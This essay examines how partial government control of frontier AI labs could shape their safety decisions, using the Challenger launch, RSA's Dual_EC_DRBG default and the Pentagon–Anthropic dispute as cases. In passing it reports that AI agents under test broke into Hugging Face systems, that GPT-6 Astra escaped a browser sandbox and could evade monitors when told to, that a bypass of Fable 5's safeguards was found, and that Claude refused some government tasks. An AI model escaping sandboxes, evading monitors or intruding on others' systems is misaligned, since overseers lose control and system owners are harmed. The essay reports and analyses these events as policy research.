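# How partial state control of private AI developers might reshape safety decisions

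## What partial state control of an AI developer is

Partial state control of an AI developer means that the company stays privately owned, but a government can direct, block or strongly influence some of its decisions. The companies in question are frontier developers, or labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and in the United States are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A government can gain this power by being a large customer, by agreeing to pay for a firm's accidents, by classifying its work, by deciding which of its staff may see that work, or by holding shares and board seats. It can do several of these at once without taking over the firm.

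Safety decisions, which have the most at stake, are choices to train, test, release, restrict or withdraw a system based on the harm it could do. The labs mostly make these choices themselves, under policies they wrote and can change. Governments have partly controlled private makers of weapons, reactors, telephone networks and cipher machines for most of a century, so there is a record of how such control affects a company's judgment, though it is an imperfect guide.

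### Between regulation and nationalization

Ordinary regulation sets rules in advance for every firm of a certain kind and lets each firm run itself within them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act both work roughly this way. To comply with them, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The state gets a method and written records, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk that remains after its precautions is acceptable.

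Under full nationalization, the state owns the company and so makes its safety decisions. The journalist Ackerman argues for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), on the ground that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes any move toward state control, and notes that every major information technology has brought calls for central management in the name of safety or security.

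In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke called government control short of full ownership "soft nationalization". They expected the US government to add controls gradually as its security concerns grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They outlined thirteen sets of policy levers, including limits on a lab's customers, rules about its personnel, control over what research it publishes, and government shareholding. They thought full ownership was unlikely partly because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and their AI work was integrated with the rest of their business. They also argued that the government wants only certain kinds of control, such as over cyber operations or weapons work, and can have those without owning anything. A government that was frightened enough might find the legal and financial obstacles easier to overcome than they look,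 so the forecast depends on fear rising over years rather than weeks. Soft nationalization is a broader term than partial state control because it includes ordinary regulation. Partial state control begins when officials can intervene in a specific decision at a specific firm.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, argues that the release of a model is the decision that matters most, and that authority over release matters more than ownership. Its main example is Anthropic's model Fable 5. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted US officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government then directed that access to the model be temporarily restricted, although Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The government held no shares in Anthropic, and there was no settled procedure for deciding who had the final say.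 By The Cairo Review's account, the agencies, the White House and the companies improvised one. The essay's argument seems right, but ownership still matters in one respect, because a shareholder profits from a release and may come to want one.

The same essay describes a path in stages. Government first gains visibility through reporting and testing, then conditional permission, meaning a say over who may use a model and when. Operational integration follows, with classified work, dependence on government contracts and priority access to hardware. Seizure is the last resort if these stages fail or a crisis intervenes. The essay's own evidence does not fit this order, since Anthropic's model Claude was already in use inside classified systems when a June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary route for showing unreleased models to the government. It is safer to treat the stages as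 kinds of control that can arrive in any order.

Beijing can steer China's AI labs without owning them, through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that having so many ways to control the labs gives Beijing less reason to seize them.

### How a lab makes a safety decision

Partial state control acts on a developer's procedure for making safety decisions. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes one such procedure in some detail.

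The work starts with capability tests. OpenAI's staff run automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and give it the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company treats even that result as a lower bound on what an attacker could do. If the scores are inconclusive, it can order slower work, such as attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory studies.

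An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed either of two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish given only a broad goal. Test scores inform the finding but do not determine it, because the committee makes what the framework calls a holistic judgment. Pressure could therefore change the finding without any change to the published policy.

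Engineers then list the ways the harm could happen, whether through a malicious user or a model acting against its instructions. They match each to a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or limiting who gets access, and measure how well the safeguard works. The committee reads their report and recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

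Anthropic's approval process is somewhat different. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the company's risk assessment and any resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints directors to the board. The board and the Trust must also approve the decision when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the dangers rivals' models already pose. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, which should include large government deals.

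The last step is the public report. OpenAI publishes test results and its reasoning for major releases. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses when a model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Both companies reserve the right to redact what they publish.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. Further tests settled the question when Astra, given a hardened browser to attack, built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the machine. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release. It had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which AI agents under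 test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the new model refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for its predecessor. At first, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber functions. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. In the accompanying *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI conceded that Astra's written reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to try.

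The framework did not require an outside body to approve any of this, so anyone able to sway a few executives could have changed the outcome without altering any of the tests.

### The means of control and what they might change

A government can influence a developer by awarding, withholding or cancelling contracts, which is called procurement leverage. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, over whether a supplier may rule out uses that the law allows, involved this kind of leverage. Contracts also influence developers less visibly through their liability terms. An indemnity, which is a government's promise to pay a contractor's liabilities for harm, can make dangerous but useful work possible, but it can also remove one of the firm's reasons to be careful.

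Classification restricts information by law to people the government has approved. A person gets this approval through a security clearance, and a company through a facility clearance, which requires its senior managers to be cleared. Some safety work falls under these rules because, as OpenAI notes, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The most familiar means of partial control are shares and directors. A golden share lets a government veto specified corporate decisions, however little of the company it owns. An outside director here means a board member whom the government appoints or approves and who has no other tie to the company. Ordinary equity is also under discussion. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that President Trump has raised the possibility of federal stakes in AI companies,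 and *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Any of these could alter a firm's risk tolerance, its secrecy, or the way it handles internal dissent. Each would leave different traces.

Risk tolerance is the probability and size of harm that a firm accepts before it stops or changes course. Evidence of a change includes a rewritten threshold, a release that the old rule would have blocked, or a safeguard that the firm drops for one customer only. Even a small edit can be evidence, as when Anthropic amended a footnote in May 2025 so that one of its security standards no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. Spending on safeguards is also evidence. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds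 about 20% in computing overhead. A lab that switched such monitoring off to meet a customer's deadline would be accepting more risk, whatever its policy said. Risk tolerance can also fall, and in the Fable 5 case the government was the more cautious party.

Secrecy concerns what outsiders and the firm's own staff can learn about a safety decision. Anthropic's policy is a useful baseline because it commits the company to disclose the existence of every redaction in its public Risk Reports and to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. It also lists national security restrictions as one of the permitted grounds for redaction. If redactions on that ground multiplied, or the group of 200 shrank to those with government clearances, secrecy would have grown measurably. Secret agreements are harder to measure because they tend to surface through leaks, lawsuits or declassification,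 often decades later.

Internal dissent covers whether employees object to a safety decision, how they do so, and what happens to them afterwards. Anthropic promises anonymous reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Evidence of change would include managers overruling objections without recording a reason, and objectors losing their access, clearance or job. A fall in complaints is weak evidence, because employees file few complaints when they are afraid as well as when they are content.

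### The limits of historical comparison

The best-documented cases are mostly disasters, because a commission will take testimony and publish memos after a rocket explodes, but not after an engineer postpones a launch. Researchers can use these records to trace, step by step, how a customer's pressure influenced a decision. They cannot use them to estimate how often government customers make their suppliers less safe, because the uneventful cases are missing.

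Several pressures also act on a firm at once, and recent changes at the labs show how easy it is to blame the wrong one. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its previous limit had been medium risk. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any such adjustment and stay more protective than the rival, but the pressure behind the change is competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, on the grounds that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. The rewrite came within weeks of the Pentagon dispute,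 so a historian with only the dates might well connect the two, although the stated reason was competition. Stated reasons can also mislead, so the more persuasive historical cases are those with internal papers that show what the decision-makers had in mind, or with a comparable firm that had no government tie.

Software can also be copied, unlike a reactor. A thief who takes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run the model anywhere. Leaks therefore matter more to AI safety than they did to the safety of a power station, and a government's insistence on tight security may protect the public as well as the state. However, a company that hosts its own model can restrict it for every user at once, which is not possible with a reactor. The pace differs too, since nuclear licensing takes far longer than Astra's 27 days. Lessons about incentives and reporting lines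 should apply to AI better than lessons about particular engineering controls.

### US government involvement since 2024

The starting point was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results with the government.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to voluntary testing by the Commerce Department unit now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The Cairo Review |
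| September 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes reporting rules for advanced models and large computing clusters | The Cairo Review |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds the 2023 order on his first day in office | Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* |
| August 2025 | The government takes a stake in the chipmaker Intel | The Cairo Review |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from its systems | Axios |
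| Late April 2026 | News emerges of White House guidance that would let agencies work around that finding | Axios |
| 5 May 2026 | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Axios |
| Late May 2026 | The White House pulls back a draft executive order on frontier models | The Cairo Review |
| Early June 2026 | Reports emerge that the National Security Agency uses Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in Chinese networks | The Cairo Review |
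| 5 June 2026 | Trump says the government may take stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Tech Times |
| June 2026 | A revised executive order creates a voluntary 30-day channel for government access before release | The Cairo Review |
| June 2026 | The government directs a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5 | The Cairo Review |
| July 2026 | Altman reportedly floats giving US sovereign funds 5% of each leading AI company | Moon |

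## Why firms find it hard to refuse a dominant government customer

A government that buys much of what a company makes can influence the company's safety decisions without giving an order. Managers who fear losing its business may agree to a request they would refuse from anyone else. This leverage usually builds up over years, before any safety question arises.

### How a buyer gains leverage

The difficulty starts with dependence on one buyer. Morton Thiokol had been NASA's only supplier of solid rocket motors for the space shuttle since 1973. Analysts put its revenue from NASA at $300 million to $400 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*. Frontier developers depend much less on the federal government because they sell mostly to businesses and consumers, but the managers who run a lab's government business may depend entirely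 on that one customer.

A supplier becomes more dependent on a customer when it acquires assets that only that customer can use. Thiokol's shuttle motor was the largest solid rocket motor the United States had flown and the only one designed for reuse, and the company had no other buyer for such a motor. *NASA's Shuttle Booster Rocket Motor Procurement* (Socolar 1986), testimony to a House subcommittee from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that the motor accounted for well over half of the country's production of large solid motors in 1984. For an AI developer, similar assets would include staff with security clearances, data centers approved for secret work, and models tuned for military tasks. However, an AI developer can move most of its chips and engineers to other work, while a rocket maker can't do the same with a casting plant.

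The threat of a second supplier can put pressure on the existing one even if no second supplier ever appears. NASA planned for one in 1974 and again in 1978. In 1979 it had Thiokol hand over the technical data a competitor would need, but it never held the competition. Rival firms revived the idea in 1984, and NASA set out its terms on 21 January 1986. A NASA official, Russell Bardos, told the Los Angeles Times that the prospect of a competitor had already helped lower the price Thiokol asked for its next contract. The terms were generous to Thiokol. By Socolar's account, NASA would guarantee it at least half of the order after next and reserve only 40 motors for the newcomer. The four interested firms put the cost of qualifying at between $52 million and $101 million, and NASA would pay none of it up front.

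Competition may also make a supplier more careful, since a buyer with two suppliers can drop the worse one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Faces Stiff Competition*, Representative Robert Torricelli called competition the best deterrent to compromises with safety.

A firm that refuses a government customer can also lose business beyond that contract. Other agencies may follow the first one's lead, and private contractors may drop the firm as a supplier to protect their own standing. The former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest alleged that the company lost government work after it turned down a request from the National Security Agency (NSA). A supply-chain risk designation, like the one the Pentagon applied to Anthropic, is meant to affect other contractors.

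### A simple model of refusal

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, combines these pressures. Suppose a government customer makes a demand that a firm considers unsafe. Managers who cared only about money would refuse only if:

s × p × H > m × V + q × X

The left side is the firm's expected loss from complying, where p is the added chance of harm, H is the cost of that harm to everyone, and s is the share of that cost the firm would bear. The right side is its expected loss from refusing. V is the value of the contract and m is the profit margin on it, so m × V is the lost profit. q is the chance that the government retaliates, and X is what the firm would then lose elsewhere.

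A firm that refused a $200 million contract with a 30% profit margin would lose $60 million in profit. If refusing also carried a 50% chance of retaliation that would cost the firm $1 billion, the expected cost of refusing would rise by $500 million, to $560 million. If the possible harm were $20 billion, a firm that would bear all of it would gain by refusing only when the probability of harm, p, was above 2.8%. The threshold would rise to 28% for a firm that would bear a tenth of the harm.

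| Share of the harm the firm bears | Refusal pays above this p, with possible retaliation | Refusal pays above this p, with no retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (s = 1) | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| A tenth (s = 0.1) | 28% | 3% |

With these numbers, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm would accept a 20% chance of a $20 billion disaster, with an expected cost to everyone of $4 billion, to avoid losing $560 million itself. Retaliation makes up almost nine-tenths of the firm's loss, so ruling it out would encourage refusal about as much as making the firm pay for all of the harm.

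In practice, the share of the harm that a company bears, s, is often well below 1. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so s shrinks as the possible harm grows, and an indemnity lowers it further.

The model leaves out conviction, reputation, and staff who would leave if the firm complied. Any of these could make managers refuse at a much lower p, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is hard to explain without them. The model also assumes that the harm depends on whether the firm refuses. If a rival would supply the same thing the next day, managers can tell themselves that refusing would cost money and protect nobody. Finally, the model treats p as known, although people usually disagree about its value.

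### Morton Thiokol and the Challenger launch

The Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the Challenger accident described how Thiokol withdrew a safety objection in a single evening. Thiokol built each of the shuttle's booster motors from steel segments stacked end to end, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas in. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to seal the gap at ignition. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

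On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. At 8:45 that evening they held a teleconference with NASA managers at the Kennedy Space Center and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the motor contract. Boisjoly argued that the worst leak of soot past an O-ring had come on the coldest earlier launch, when the rings were at 53°F. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much more had leaked on the colder flight, but he had no data to quantify the danger.

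Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster program, said he could not recommend a launch either. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, rejected their reasoning and reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later testified that he might have used some of those words while objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

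Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly, with photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson, with a sketch of the joint, kept arguing until they saw that the managers were no longer listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said that they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. Mason later testified that they had considered tests in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of it. At about 11 pm Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

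Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay after the call and was told it was not his concern. Marshall's managers did not tell the officials who made the final launch decision about Thiokol's objections. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known. Challenger lifted off the next morning at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

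Lund's testimony helps to explain the reversal. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening its managers felt they had to prove that it was not, and they could not. Brian Russell, a Thiokol program manager who was in the room, said in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that it was impossible to prove the motor would fail, because the engineers were claiming only that the risk had gone up. A dominant customer can change what a supplier has to prove without mentioning money. An AI developer's safety committee also has to judge probabilities that nobody can calculate, so which side has to prove its case matters just as much there.

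The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer." The evidence for that motive is circumstantial. Talks on an order for at least 120 more motors had begun two weeks before the call, and NASA had set out its terms for a second supplier six days before it. But none of the participants the commission quoted recalled anyone mentioning the contract during the break, and Mason testified that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had little effect on his thinking. A company spokesman argued that no competitor could take business from Thiokol for at least five years.

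Hardy had promised not to overrule the contractor, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch that night by repeating its advice against it. If commercial fear did influence Thiokol's managers, they were therefore probably afraid of harming the company's later relationship with NASA.

### What the launch cost Thiokol and its engineers

Thiokol paid little to NASA for the accident. According to GAO's *Space Shuttle Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), NASA considered making the company replace the destroyed hardware, and perhaps the shuttle itself, at its own expense. NASA's lawyers expected Thiokol to raise several defenses, possibly including a claim that NASA had used economic duress to get the launch recommendation while the two were negotiating another contract. NASA settled, partly because a long court case could have delayed the space program.

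Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees on condition that NASA not formally find it responsible. NASA reimbursed the redesign and recovery work, at an estimated $505 million, but paid no profit on it. Even after the reduction, the maximum fee Thiokol could earn under the contract rose from $84.4 million to $86 million. The reduction was about 2% of the redesign and recovery bill. In the model's terms, s was very small, at least in Thiokol's dealings with NASA, partly because NASA also depended on Thiokol.

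Accounts differ on what the original contract penalized. The Public's Radio reports a $10 million penalty for any launch delay caused by the boosters, which would have directly encouraged launching. GAO, which examined the contract files, described a $10 million reduction if a mission lost lives or the vehicle. GAO's version is more likely to be right, in which case the contract penalized accidents and the pressure to launch came from elsewhere. Still, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that NASA's contract incentives mostly emphasized cost and schedule and did not adequately promote safety.

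The engineers who had objected fared worse than the company. Boisjoly described his treatment in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*. Thiokol's lawyers advised its witnesses to answer only yes or no, but Boisjoly gave a member of the commission a packet of his memos. Ed Garrison, the head of the company's aerospace group, then had him kept away from NASA, while managers kept telling him he was important to the redesign. Garrison later rebuked him for exposing the company's internal problems. Boisjoly stopped work in July 1986, and from January 1987 he lived on disability payments of 60% of his former salary.

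Thiokol also transferred McDonald, who had been the first to tell the commission about the recommendation against launching. The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reported that Garrison denied that either transfer was a punishment or that NASA was involved. But Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, had just told another newspaper that things would be different once the inquiry ended, because the company paid people to work and "not to wander around the country gossiping with people."

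More than 30 senators protested, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Members of Congress vowed that Thiokol would never get another NASA contract if it punished the engineers. The company gave way and, according to The Public's Radio, put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joints. Boisjoly thought the restoration was superficial, and wrote that some colleagues who had kept quiet were promoted. The threat to Thiokol's contracts did protect dissent in this case, but only after seven deaths and a public inquiry.

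### Vaughan's rival explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent ten years on the case and proposed a different explanation, the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People accept a small departure from what they expected, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the departure looks normal. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, Vaughan rejected the usual story, in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. PSNet's summary (2005) lists a second cause, that knowledge was scattered among groups that tended to keep it to themselves.

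The Rogers Commission's history of the joint supports much of this. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a damaged O-ring. As the damage recurred, both organizations raised the amount they considered acceptable. Marshall placed a formal launch constraint on the joint in July 1985, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row.

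In the early years some of NASA's engineers were more worried than Thiokol was, the reverse of a customer pushing a careful supplier into danger. Leon Ray and John Miller at Marshall called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable" in 1979, but failed to persuade either Thiokol or their own managers. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of Marshall, defends the center's managers, arguing that they had studied the joints and sincerely believed them safe. The House Committee on Science and Technology put most of the blame on years of poor technical decisions by leaders at both NASA and Thiokol, although it found that the drive for 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe launches.

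Normalization explains why a 53°F limit seemed unreasonable to Mulloy after 24 successful flights, and why Mason found old test results reassuring. It explains less well why Thiokol's managers used a half-hour break to drop the written recommendation against launching that they had just backed. They had no new test data, but the customer had objected.

The two explanations are compatible. Normalization lowers people's estimate of p, and procurement leverage gives the firm more to lose by refusing. Managers who already think the danger is small need only a little pressure from a customer to give way. The evidence does not show how much each contributed. Vaughan's work also gives reason not to read the refusal model too literally, since Thiokol's managers may never have consciously weighed the contract against the risk. If so, a rule against retaliation might have changed little that night,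 because the managers would still have regarded the damage as normal.

### RSA and the Dual_EC_DRBG generator

The security company RSA had years to reconsider a decision that favored a government customer. RSA sold BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies used to add encryption to their products. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so the toolkit needed a good source of random numbers. One of its sources was Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that the NSA had developed in the early 2000s and that relies on fixed, published constants. Whoever chose those constants could have kept a secret that let them predict the rest of the generator's output from a small sample, and so work out users' keys.

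Menn (2013) reported for Reuters that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract under which RSA made the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE, a setting many users never change. The sum was small for the NSA but large for the RSA division concerned, which had annual revenue of $27.5 million according to Tom's Guide's *NSA Paid RSA $10 Million to Use Flawed Security Standard*. Computerworld reported that RSA's use of the generator also helped the NSA persuade the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to approve it.

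Two researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, pointed out the likely backdoor in 2007, the year NIST standardized the generator according to Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of "Extended Random"*. RSA kept the generator as its default for six more years. In 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden effectively confirmed the suspicion. RSA changed the default only after NIST withdrew the standard that September, according to Princeton's CITP, a technology policy center.

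RSA "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to put a generator it knew to be flawed into its products. Its statement, reproduced in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, said RSA chose the generator as its default in 2004 as part of an industry-wide effort to strengthen encryption, in which the NSA then had a trusted role. EFF, a digital rights group, called this a non-denial because RSA could have taken the money without knowing about the flaw. Tom's Guide dates both the contract and the change of default to 2006. If the contract does date from 2006 and RSA is right about 2004, the payment cannot have caused the original choice, though it may have helped keep the generator as the default.

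Nobody has reported that the NSA threatened RSA, so this looks more like a purchase than coercion. Changing a default costs a software company almost nothing, which would make most of a $10 million payment profit. The possible harm fell on users who did not know about the payment and so could not hold RSA responsible, which kept s close to zero while the contract stayed secret. RSA also had an innocent reason to comply, because the NSA was one of the most respected authorities on the product's safety. That excuse is plausible for 2004 but much weaker for the years after 2007, when outside researchers had published their reasons for doubt and RSA left the default as it was.

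## The Pentagon's contract terms and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic refused a contract term wanted by the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. By refusing, the company risked losing far more than RSA had gained when it took a government customer's money and kept a setting that suited the customer. The refusal led to two lawsuits, and the judges' rulings describe in unusual detail how officials used procurement to pressure an AI developer.

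### From the contract to the deadline

Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through partner companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

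Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one and allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets on its own, and mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

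In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

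Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft language by email for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin found that these private talks stayed respectful.

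Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

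### The March designations

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

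The paperwork came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page risk memo 2 March, and Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while the appeals court dated it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

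Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defense. The original agreement was worth at most $200 million, so almost all the financial pressure came from retaliation, as in the refusal model above.

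### What the two statutes require

Congress wrote both laws to keep dangerous technology out of government systems. They use similar language, but differ in ways that mattered in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
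| What officials must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Main procedural check | Officials must explain to Congress which lesser measures they considered | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security need justifies a delay |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, the only court the law allows |

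Neither law gives the Pentagon power over everything a contractor does. Under § 3252, for example, the secretary can exclude a supplier from national security systems, but cannot order other agencies to drop it or forbid contractors to deal with it elsewhere. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for imposing that ban on contractors.

### Why the courts disagreed

On 26 March, Lin blocked the § 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. Its judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against the courts' interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to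 the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a security concern. Michael's memo partly attributed the rise in risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers argued that the result would have been the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin held that they had not shown this.

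Lin also found that the memo's main technical claim was wrong. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term.

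The procedural faults she found are a warning for anyone designing safety rules. The Pentagon's own regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead while he was negotiating the contract, so the official with the strongest interest in winning the dispute judged how dangerous Anthropic was. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the required discussion of less intrusive measures.

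On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

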